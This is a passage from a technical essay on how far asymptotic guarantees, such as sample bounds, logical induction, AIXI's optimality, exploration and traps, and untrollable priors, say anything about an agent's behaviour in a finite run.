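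A standard calculation shows how many examples are enough when a hypothesis comes late in the order. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one source and a class contains n hypotheses. With 95% probability, every hypothesis in the class has a sample error rate within five percentage points of its true error rate, provided the sample has at least about 200 · (ln n + 3.7) examples. That is about 1340 examples for n = 20, 1800 for n = 200 and 3500 for a million. For a class of 10^1,000,000 hypotheses, it is about 460 million. An arbitrary order is therefore practical for hypotheses that come reasonably early, but not for those that come late enough.

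Rob answered that the order matters to how the method works. He cited a 1998 book by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, which splits a model's true error into its error on the sample and a term that depends on the capacity of its class. The method is meant for samples small enough for the second term to matter. The quantity that the method minimizes therefore includes a preference for simpler classes. Vapnik also gives a rule for choosing a class based on sample size, and the convergence rate he proves depends on a property of this rule.

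Kosoy is right about the mathematics of the penalty. It measures the capacity of a class, whichever models the class contains, so it can't show that the small classes contain good ones. But structural risk minimization has an advantage that the logical inductor lacks. A class's place in the list translates into a sample size, after which the estimates are reliable with a stated probability, because the examples are independent draws from one source. A trader's place translates only into a sum of money, and how many days that sum covers depends on when the proofs arrive.

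Rob wasn't sure that a program could order traders by complexity, as Kosoy had suggested. Kosoy explained that it could. Finding the shortest program for a trader is impossible in general, but reading off the length of a given program is easy. The method is to fix a universal machine, impose a time limit on the programs, and give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). With suitably encoded programs, the ceiling becomes 3 · 2^(ℓ+b). Sorting the programs by length and keeping the weight 2^(−k) for place k would not be enough. About a million programs have fewer than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program could have a ceiling of around 2^1,000,000 dollars instead of 12.6 million.

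The choice of universal machine then matters, as it does for Solomonoff's M. If translating programs from one machine to another takes a 100-bit interpreter, a trader's ceiling can rise by a factor of 2^100, which allows about 660 more winning bets if the trader reinvests its winnings. Translation also changes running times, so a trader that meets the time limit on one machine may exceed it on another. Kosoy said she had no idea whether different machines would produce similar logical inductors.

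## Agents that act: AIXI and asymptotic optimality

Solomonoff's M receives the true next bit after each prediction, however bad the prediction was, and its predictions don't affect later data. AIXI has neither advantage. An agent that pulls the left lever doesn't find out what reward the right lever would have given. Some actions also lead into a trap, a situation the agent cannot leave, however well it acts afterwards.

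AIXI retains part of M's reliability. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1 while it follows that policy. Its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever, so it can correctly predict everything that happens to it and still miss a much better course of action.

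### Value from where the agent stands

Most of the papers on this question replace a fixed horizon with discounting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, for some γ between 0 and 1. The examples below use γ = 0.9. Let hₜ be everything the agent has done and seen before step t. The value of a policy π at that point is

V(π, hₜ) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …],

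where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over what the true environment might do. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1. V*(hₜ) is the highest value attainable from hₜ onwards, even by a policy that knows the environment.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two kinds of asymptotic optimality. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them,

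V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall vanishes in every environment:

(1/n) · Σ [V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ)] → 0 as n → ∞, summed over t from 1 to n.

If chance plays a part, the convergence must have probability 1. In both formulas hₜ is the history that the policy itself has produced.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal in an environment with two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so its average shortfall over that time is at most about 0.00002. But at each of those steps its value is at least 0.1 below the best attainable, and there are infinitely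 many such steps.

Now suppose the first action determines every later reward, which is always 1 if the agent goes left and always 0 if it goes right. An agent that goes right has a shortfall of 1 at the first step. From the second step on, no policy could get it any reward, so V* and its own value are both 0, and the shortfall is 0. An agent that goes left has a value of 1 out of a possible 1, so its shortfall is also 0. Both agents are therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment.

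Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and think this is probably unavoidable. The alternative is to measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Suppose there is a second environment in which left and right swap roles. No agent can tell the two apart before its first action, so any fixed choice loses about a million in reward over a million steps in one of them. An agent that tosses a coin loses half a million on average in each. As Leike notes, this is why no agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than time in general environments. Asymptotic optimality is attainable in more cases only because it ignores the reward the agent has already forfeited.

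### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010) and extended the result to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

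*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens with a much smaller set of hypotheses. A safe lever always pays ½. A risky lever either pays 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever. The agent assigns probability ½ to "forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so the probability that the risky lever already pays at step 0 is ¼. Trying it once and returning to the safe lever if it fails has value 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45, or about 0.59. Never trying it has value 0.5, so the agent should explore.

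Suppose it tries the risky lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever never pays is now 102/103. In that case another try would reduce the agent's value to at most 0.45. Even if the agent could count on a value of 1 in all other cases, trying again would be worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never touches the risky lever again. By the same calculation, one failed try at any step from 9 onwards is enough to end exploration for good. If the risky lever starts paying after the last try, the agent collects ½ at every step while 1 is available, so it fails even the weak definition.

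The agent in this example makes no error of reasoning, since by its own probabilities another try would lower its expected reward. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concludes that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense but that its behaviour is "still the most rational one".

### The dogmatic prior

An agent with a sufficiently bad prior may not explore even once. Leike and Hutter construct such a prior for any computable policy π, however poor. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted combination of all environments that AIXI uses for its predictions. Then they define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

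ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is universal too.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change their weights from 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets no reward under ν and a value of at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1+ε). If it keeps following π, its value is the same as under ξ alone. AIXI with the prior ξ′ therefore follows π whenever π's expected future value under ξ is above ε. With ε = 0.01, departing is worth at most 0.0099, and an expected value of 0.02 is enough to keep AIXI following π forever. Experience can't correct the mistake, because AIXI would have to depart from π to find out whether doing so really loses all reward.

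Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent predicts bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching prior also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half. The threat does not deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, so such an agent does learn to predict.

The change of universal machine behind such a prior can be small in one direction, since the new machine needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run the original machine's programs, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. For Solomonoff's M, seven extra bits in the shortest program for a sequence would allow at most seven more rounds in which M gives the true bit a probability below one half. The same seven bits can make AIXI follow π forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that limits how much changing the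 machine can alter Kolmogorov complexity.

Their result for finite lifetimes is broader. If AIXI cares only about its first m steps, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI must follow that policy for all m steps. So someone who knows only that an agent is AIXI with some universal prior can't rule out any behaviour in a run of known length. The logical induction criterion has the same weakness, since a logical inductor can begin with any prices. But a logical inductor always recovers from a bad start, while AIXI with a dogmatic prior may not.

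Two older claims for AIXI still hold despite these results, but they mean little. The first is that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by its own prior. Leike and Hutter build another universal prior that gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Under that prior, AIXI's average is at most ε, while any agent that starts differently gets at least 1 − ε. The second claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. Wherever a rival policy first differs from the original, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the original's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

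The descriptions of AIXI in the 2025 and 2026 papers cited in the opening section are consistent with these theorems. *A Model-Free Universal AI* also states the impossibility of strong asymptotic optimality only for deterministic agents, a condition that some earlier papers omit.

### What no deterministic agent can do

The abstract of Lattimore and Hutter's paper states that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but the theorem is narrower. It applies to the class of all deterministic computable environments, with a computable discount function and policies that assign one definite action to each history.

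To see how the proof works for γ = 0.9, suppose some policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal. In one environment, "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. Playing down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.9³ · ½, or about 0.36, while always playing up has a value of 0.5. So there is a step T after which π never plays down three times in a row.

A second environment is identical up to step T. After that, the third down in a row earns a reward of 1, and so does every later down. This environment is computable because T is a fixed number. Since π never plays the three downs, it observes no difference between the environments. It keeps receiving at most ½ per step, although always playing down would be worth at least 0.9², or 0.81. Its shortfall is therefore at least 0.31 at every step after T, which contradicts the assumption about π. For other computable discount functions,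 the argument gives a shortfall of at least ¼.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. A computable environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy always receives 0 when it could receive 1. This argument applies Putnam's argument against computable predictors to actions.

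The other limit concerns agents that look further ahead over time. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), then at step t half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. In some environments, an agent can reach a better reward only by exploring for t consecutive steps, starting at step t. An agent at step one million would have to explore for another million steps to find it, and repeating such searches forever would keep its average performance from approaching the optimum. For this discount function, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

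### Agents that keep exploring

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal policy. Given a list of all deterministic computable environments, it acts optimally for the first one that fits the history so far. At each step k, with probability 1/k, it also begins a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. On average, these bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps, but they keep occurring and grow long enough to expose any error that matters. The policy is not computable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

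Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, needs no separate bursts of exploration. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall tends to 0 in every environment of a countable class. This third kind of guarantee is called asymptotic optimality in mean, and it allows the agent to keep making bad mistakes forever as long as their probability tends to 0.

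Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a detour of two actions might lead to a better reward from some unknown step onwards, but in the true environment never does. The agent keeps sampling environments in which the detour does lead to the better reward, so it keeps starting the detour. Halfway along, the agent's value is at least 0.045 below the best attainable.

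Leike and colleagues also prove that average regret per step tends to 0 if the environment satisfies a recoverability condition and the discount function is suitable. The condition requires that if the agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one, the expected loss in value from that point tends to 0 as t grows. This is very demanding with geometric discounting, because the agent's horizon stays the same length, so the environment must allow ever faster recovery. Neither theorem gives a rate, and Leike and colleagues write that for classes this large, "concrete PAC/convergence rates are likely impossible". A PAC rate would bound the time needed to become approximately optimal with high probability.

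*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proved that an agent that acts at random can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, which had been an open question. Randomness helps because the agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it does so about 14 times in the first million steps, about 14 more times by step 10^12, and infinitely often overall. The agent therefore never reaches a last exploration, after which a hostile environment could change without the agent finding out.

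Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are plans for the next m steps that it expects to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to take the next step of the plan. Because Inq's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring tends to 0. In the limit, Inq can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, so it can pick the best. The proof requires the agent's horizon to stay bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. Inq is also uncomputable, and no computable policy, random or not, could replace it for this class.

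The construction shows how far such a theorem can be from giving a useful rate. For an expedition of length m, Inq takes each planned step with probability at most 1/(m²(m+1)), and it decides again at every step whether to continue. For m = 10, this bound is 1/1100. Because the theorem concerns infinite time, its proof can rely on Inq completing all ten steps even though the probability of this may be no more than (1/1100)^10, or about 4 · 10^(−31).

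The proof also contains a bound on total exploration, which resembles the mistake bound for M but is much weaker. For each m, if the probability of beginning an m-step expedition at each time step is raised to the power m + 1, the expected sum of the results over all time is finite, with a bound inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true environment. This bound therefore grows at least as fast as 2^K for an environment of complexity K, whereas the bound on M's errors grows in proportion to K.

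### Curiosity and traps

Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent must enter every trap, since any of them could hide a large reward. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim in 2020.

The first step is a lemma that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. If a program can recognize a situation and that situation keeps recurring forever, the agent will carry out any computable plan from it infinitely often, for as many steps in a row as one likes. Suppose the agent stopped after the tenth time. Some computable environment matches the true one until the plan is carried out an eleventh time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would fall short in that environment, which contradicts its guarantee for every computable environment.

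The argument assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If the value did approach 1, the imagined reward would be no improvement. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption.

Suppose that destruction stays accessible, meaning that some recognizable situation recurs forever, and that from it some computable plan of fixed length would destroy the agent with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the agent tries the plan again and again. If ε = 1%, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1000, and its chance of surviving forever is 0. So with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call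 the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot even destroy itself has usually lost most of its other powers. They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the danger recurs with a positive long-run frequency.

The theorem applies to any event, and "destruction" is deliberately left undefined, so the theorem's force depends partly on how the word is interpreted. Destruction may also become inaccessible without harm to the agent, for example because someone has fenced off a cliff. The theorem is itself a limit result and doesn't specify when destruction would occur. If the only trap lies at the end of a particular sequence of ten steps, an agent that explores as little as Inq might avoid it for longer than any real run would last.

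Even so, the theorem changes the significance of AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal. AIXI fails because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. One of them recalls suspecting as a child that he could fly if he only jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. But the dogmatic prior shows that an agent can also refuse to explore for bad reasons. Asymptotic optimality requires too much exploration in a dangerous world, while an agent that maximizes expected reward under an arbitrary universal prior may not explore at all.

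Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or an agent already known to be safe. Mentee normally takes the action it believes has the best prospects, but it is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. They prove that the probability of asking the mentor tends to 0 and that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. These results require that Mentee's horizon is bounded and that the possibilities it considers include both the true environment and the mentor's policy.

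A simplified version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three exploring agents (Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp), all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor in about 7% of steps.

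Mentee's guarantee requires a trustworthy mentor. Even with one, Mentee may enter a trap while acting on its own beliefs if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current situation, so Mentee would satisfy it even if already in a trap. The theorem doesn't specify how long the agent needs supervision.

### Finite bounds for shorter lists

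Agents can have finite bounds if the list of possible environments is short enough. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) assumes a finite list of N deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the highest reward and acts optimally for it. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again. If no observation ever contradicts it, the agent receives the reward it expected, and no environment still on the list would allow a higher one.

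Each contradiction can spoil only a limited number of steps before it, because rewards further away hardly count. The agent is therefore within ε of the best attainable value at all but at most

N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ)

steps. In this formula values are plain discounted sums, which go up to 10 for γ = 0.9. For 1000 environments and ε = 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, the limit is about 46,000 steps.

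This is a mistake bound, so, as with the bound for M, nobody knows when the bad steps will come. If two environments on the list first differ at step 10^100, the agent may make its last mistake around then. The bound also doesn't protect against traps. Suppose the list contains two environments in which the first action fixes the reward at 1 or 0 forever, with the good and bad actions swapped between them. The agent picks one environment and acts on it, and if it picks the wrong one, it gets reward 0 forever. The bound counts at most one bad step in this case.

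If the environments on the list are random, observations rarely rule one out completely, so Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards an environment when the history is too improbable under it compared with the best-fitting alternative. With high probability, the value the agent achieves eventually gets within any given tolerance of the best value and stays there, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

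Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, supply a finite bound for the random case. Their agent, MERL, looks for the two environments still on its list, and the policy, for which the predicted values differ most. If the difference is more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for a set number of steps and compares the reward it gets with the two predictions. If all the remaining environments roughly agree, it acts optimally for one of them. It drops an environment whose predictions have been too far off for too long. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which MERL is more than ε below the best value is at most of the order of

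N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors.

With the constants from the proof, the bound is much larger than this formula suggests. For 1000 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is a little under 10^18 steps, or about 25 years at a billion steps per second. A finite bound can therefore be as useless in practice as a limit without a rate, though the true number of steps may be far smaller, since the constants come from a proof designed to be general.

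For infinite classes, Lattimore and colleagues identify compactness as the key condition. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any tolerance, there is a finite set of environments such that every member of the class is within that tolerance of at least one of them. The size of that set then replaces N. Without compactness, there is in general no finite bound that holds for the whole class. For example, suppose an agent must answer a new yes-or-no question at every step and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer. If the first n correct answers can be any sequence, any agent gets about half of them wrong on average across the possible sequences. A class that contains all such environments for every n therefore has no finite limit on mistakes that holds for every member. The class of all computable environments is one such class.

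One could instead allow only environments with programs of at most K bits, as in the bounds for M. About two million programs have at most 20 bits. A predictor that starts with equal weights on two million deterministic hypotheses gives the true bit a probability below one half at most 21 times. For an agent facing the same number of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's bound allows about 97 million bad steps. For programs of up to 1000 bits, the limits rise to about 1000 such predictions for the predictor and around 10^303 bad steps for the agent.

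Better proofs can't remove most of this gap for general classes, because Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to N and matches their upper bound except for logarithmic factors. If only one of N levers gives a reward, each failed pull rules out only that lever. A predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, which rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight.

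## Whether limit results rule out failures

One reply to the critics is that limit theorems are useful for finding faults, even if they can't certify good behaviour. The argument assumes that if a method lacks some property even with unlimited time, more time or faster hardware won't supply it. It also assumes that a method with a fault that can't be fixed isn't worth building or approximating. A designer can therefore use limit theorems to discard methods before asking how fast any of them work.

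Garrabrant and colleagues make a partly similar argument. They consider formal logic inadequate for modelling self-reference and probability theory inadequate for modelling uncertainty about logic. They also expect reliable systems to be easier to design if engineers can relate practical approximations to algorithms "known to behave well in principle". Probability theory, for example, leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts. More computing time can't fix this, because the theory already assumes that the reasoner has finished every calculation.

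The first premise is close to a definition, but it is weaker than it sounds. An error fails to tend to zero if it exceeds some fixed tolerance on infinitely many days, and all of those days may come long after any real run has ended. A forecaster that is perfect until day 10^100 and wrong on every day afterwards has an incurable fault in this sense, but it would still be well worth using. The second premise is the doubtful one, because whether a fault matters depends on when it appears.

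### A prior that no program can approach

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen proposed requirements for reasoning about unproved mathematics. The first is that a program should be able to calculate the probabilities and refine them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this excludes an otherwise attractive proposal by Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. Hutter, Ng and colleagues wanted a prior that lets a reasoner confirm general laws from examples. They adopted the logician Haim Gaifman's condition that the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it.

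Suppose a law has initial probability 0.1, and the probability that the first n numbers all obey it falls towards 0.1 as n grows. After n successes, the law's probability is 0.1 divided by the probability of those successes, so it tends to 1. If the probability of the successes fell only to 0.3, which Gaifman's condition rules out, the law's probability would never rise above one third, however many examples the reasoner saw.

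In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition requires a prior to give probability 1 to every true sentence. Take a program that never halts. For each n, running it for n steps proves that it has not halted by step n, so that statement has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, "it never halts" also has probability 1, even if the axioms can't prove it. Repeating the argument for sentences with more and more uses of "for every" and "there is" extends the result to all true sentences of arithmetic. A program that approximated such a prior would have to settle on the right answer to every arithmetical question after changing its answer only finitely many times, and no program can do that.

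Garrabrant and colleagues credit Will Sawin and Abram Demski with eliminating this prior. The two proved a more general theorem at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes. The theorem applies to any program whose probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence conditions and tend to 1 for every true sentence of the form "for every x, F(x)", where a calculation can check F for any given x. Such a program gives some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that…" arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

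For example, let ψ be the self-referential sentence "for every day there is a later day on which the probability of ψ is below 1%". Suppose ψ is false. Then from some day on, its probability is always at least 1%. That fact has the form "for every x, F(x)", so the reasoner becomes certain of it. But it implies that ψ is false, so the probability of ψ must tend to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1%. So ψ is true, and its limiting probability is at most 1%.

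The theorem rules out meeting all the requirements at once, so designers have to choose which one to drop. Hutter and colleagues give up computability to keep the confirmation of general laws. Logical inductors are computable, but their limiting price for a true general law is below a dollar if the law has no proof. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* recounts an earlier proposal by Demski, a coherent assignment of probabilities that draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. A program can approximate it by undoing a choice whenever a hidden contradiction turns up. But by the same theorem, it can't become certain of every true general law either.

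Garrabrant and colleagues also rule out an obvious way of using Solomonoff's M for arithmetic. One could number all sentences, let the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true, and condition M on more axioms every day. The probability that M gives to all the axioms so far would approach zero, because otherwise a universal machine fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which is impossible. M's conditional probabilities would therefore be ratios of two numbers that both approach zero, and they are not guaranteed to behave well.

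### Waiting for the proof

The proof-searching reasoner from the opening section would pass a test that required only correctness about theorems in the limit. *Logical Induction* therefore also requires timely learning, and this reasoner fails that requirement. In the example of the program prg, for every n, it still gives the nth sentence probability 0 on day n, because it doesn't find the proof until day 2ⁿ.

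It also gives probability 0 to both an undecided sentence and its negation, a fault that anyone could notice at once. Without waiting for a proof of either, a trader can get a share of each for nothing, and the pair is worth a dollar in every consistent world.

Demski's assignment is coherent in the limit, so it doesn't have this second fault there. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and say their own method's main appeal is that its beliefs become reasonable in a timely manner. But timely learning is also a limit property, so a market that copied the waiting reasoner for a million days and a logical inductor afterwards would pass the stricter test. Someone with a full description of both methods could use the test to tell them apart, but not from their prices alone over those million days.

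### A sentence about its own price

As the opening section explained, traders' orders must vary continuously with prices because of sentences like χ, "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for prices that a certain adjustment leaves unchanged. The adjustment adds to each sentence's price the number of shares that the traders' combined firm would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If a sentence's price doesn't change, the firm either doesn't trade in that sentence, buys it for a full dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit.

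Suppose the firm buys one share of χ at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price. The adjustment then moves every price below 50 cents up to a dollar and every other price down to zero, so no price stays unchanged. But if the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays unchanged.

For example, suppose a trader buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents, and changes its order evenly in between. If nobody else trades, the price settles at 50 cents and χ is false. If a second trader always sells a tenth of a share, the price settles at 49.9 cents, where the first trader buys that tenth, and χ is true. The difference of a tenth of a cent changes whether χ is true but hardly changes the first trader's order.

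Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. The best you can do is stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it.

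On every day, including the first, there are prices at which the firm can't profit, and the algorithm finds prices close enough to keep the firm's gain tiny. The price of χ is guaranteed to approach 50 cents only in the limit, since the traders that exploit mistakes about χ may not have joined the firm yet. The case against abrupt trading depends only on the daily result. Abrupt orders can leave the market without a workable price the first time anyone asks about χ, so this fault would matter in a short run.

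### True theorems that mislead

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a failure to converge that can also begin early. A reasoner starts with coherent probabilities and, whenever it learns a theorem, discards the possibilities the theorem excludes. Learning that A implies B excludes the cases in which A is true and B is false, which tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. The essay gives the real-life example of someone who may come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the bizarre Banach–Tarski paradox.

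Someone who chooses which theorems the reasoner sees can exploit this. Suppose A starts at 50%, and the reasoner treats the chosen consequences of A as independent coin tosses. Each proof that A implies one of them halves the odds on A, so ten proofs bring A below 0.1%. Proofs that other statements imply A raise the odds, and twenty of those then bring A above 99.9%. Alternating between the two kinds of proof can keep the reasoner's belief swinging forever, even though every theorem is true.

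*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a design that avoids this. Its reasoner treats the sentences it learns as random draws, and any undecided sentence could be drawn next. The probability of an undecided sentence therefore never falls below the chance of drawing it or rises above 1 minus the chance of drawing its negation. The reasoner's beliefs converge whatever the order of the proofs, even for sentences that are never decided.

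The bounds on each probability hold at every moment, so repairing a failure in the limit has produced a guarantee for finite runs, though it may be a weak one. If the chances of drawing a sentence and its negation are each one in a million, the reasoner's belief in the sentence can still move almost all the way from 0 to 1 before it converges.

### Which results apply to a finite run

A positive limit theorem, such as provability induction, implies nothing by itself about the first million days. It can still show that a set of requirements is consistent, and Kosoy defended logical induction as an existence proof that certain asymptotic requirements can be met. The algorithm meets the first twelve of the paper's seventeen requirements, so no theorem can rule out that combination. Knowing this helps in choosing which requirements to aim for, but not in deciding whether to trust the probabilities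 the algorithm assigns today.

Impossibility theorems cover a whole class of methods, and what they imply for a finite run depends on how the proof works. Putnam's construction makes any computable predictor lose at least one bit in every round. The proof that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal produces a shortfall only after some step T, which may be very late. Sawin and Demski's theorem is closer to the second case, because the probability of ψ ends up at 1% or less but could have any value on a given day.

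An impossibility theorem can rule out a whole system of beliefs without ruling out any finite set of answers. Some philosophers hold that probabilities have to add up only over finite collections of mutually exclusive events. This permits a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which some ticket is sure to win although each has probability 0. One argument for this view, reported by Hutter and colleagues, is that real experience is always finite, so rules about infinite collections have no practical relevance.

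*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues for the opposite conclusion, that agents with limited powers should use probabilities that add up over infinite collections as well as finite ones. Its argument rests on a theorem that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can compute probabilities that add up only over finite collections. Yet for any finite list of questions, both kinds of probabilities can give the same answers, so nobody could tell from an agent's answers which kind it uses.

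The critics' objection doesn't apply to results that hold on every day, such as the upper bounds on M's extra log loss and the firm's daily gain, and the lower bound on an undecided sentence's probability in the untrollable design. These bounds may, however, be too loose to be useful.

### False alarms and missed faults

A critic can object that judging methods by their limits accepts some bad methods and rejects some good ones. For example, a market can pass despite a million days of nonsense prices, while an algorithm that stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3 fails, even though no one could run it long enough to reach that trader.

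A reasoner could even fail some limit tests while doing as well as anyone could. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example about calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the sentences a reasoner gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. They consider sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't calculate these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%.

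The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, nine times as many as all the earlier clusters together. If its sentences are true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the eleventh cluster is then false, the share drops to 10% or less. The share keeps swinging this way as long as true and false clusters keep appearing, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that the frequency of truth match the prices if it settles down, and that it return to agreement again and again if it doesn't.

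The best answer to the critic is that a failure in the limit often has a cause that is present early on, as in several of the cases above. The waiting reasoner misprices sentences from the first day, abrupt trading can leave the market without a price on the first day, and ten well-chosen proofs are enough to mislead the trollable reasoner. AIXI's failure can also begin early. In the example with the safe and risky levers, one unsuccessful try at step 9 ended exploration for good, though it is debatable whether stopping was a mistake.

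The answer is less convincing for Hutter and colleagues' prior and for M applied to arithmetic. Both cases involve a definite obstacle, but the proofs don't identify a day by which an approximation must have gone wrong. A program might approximate the prior well on all the sentences anyone cares about. The answer fails completely for the clusters, because the reasoner has no fault.

In the clearest cases, the fault is a rule that the method applies every day, such as waiting for a proof or discarding excluded possibilities. In the algorithm with the shortened list, the fault is a cap on the number of traders, and the size of the cap determines when it begins to matter. If the algorithm stopped after the tenth trader instead of number 3↑↑↑3, its prices could differ from the uncapped algorithm's as early as day 11. Both capped versions lose the guarantee in the limit for the same reason, so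 a designer has to look at the size of the cap to tell which one is usable.

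## Whether limit results lead to rates

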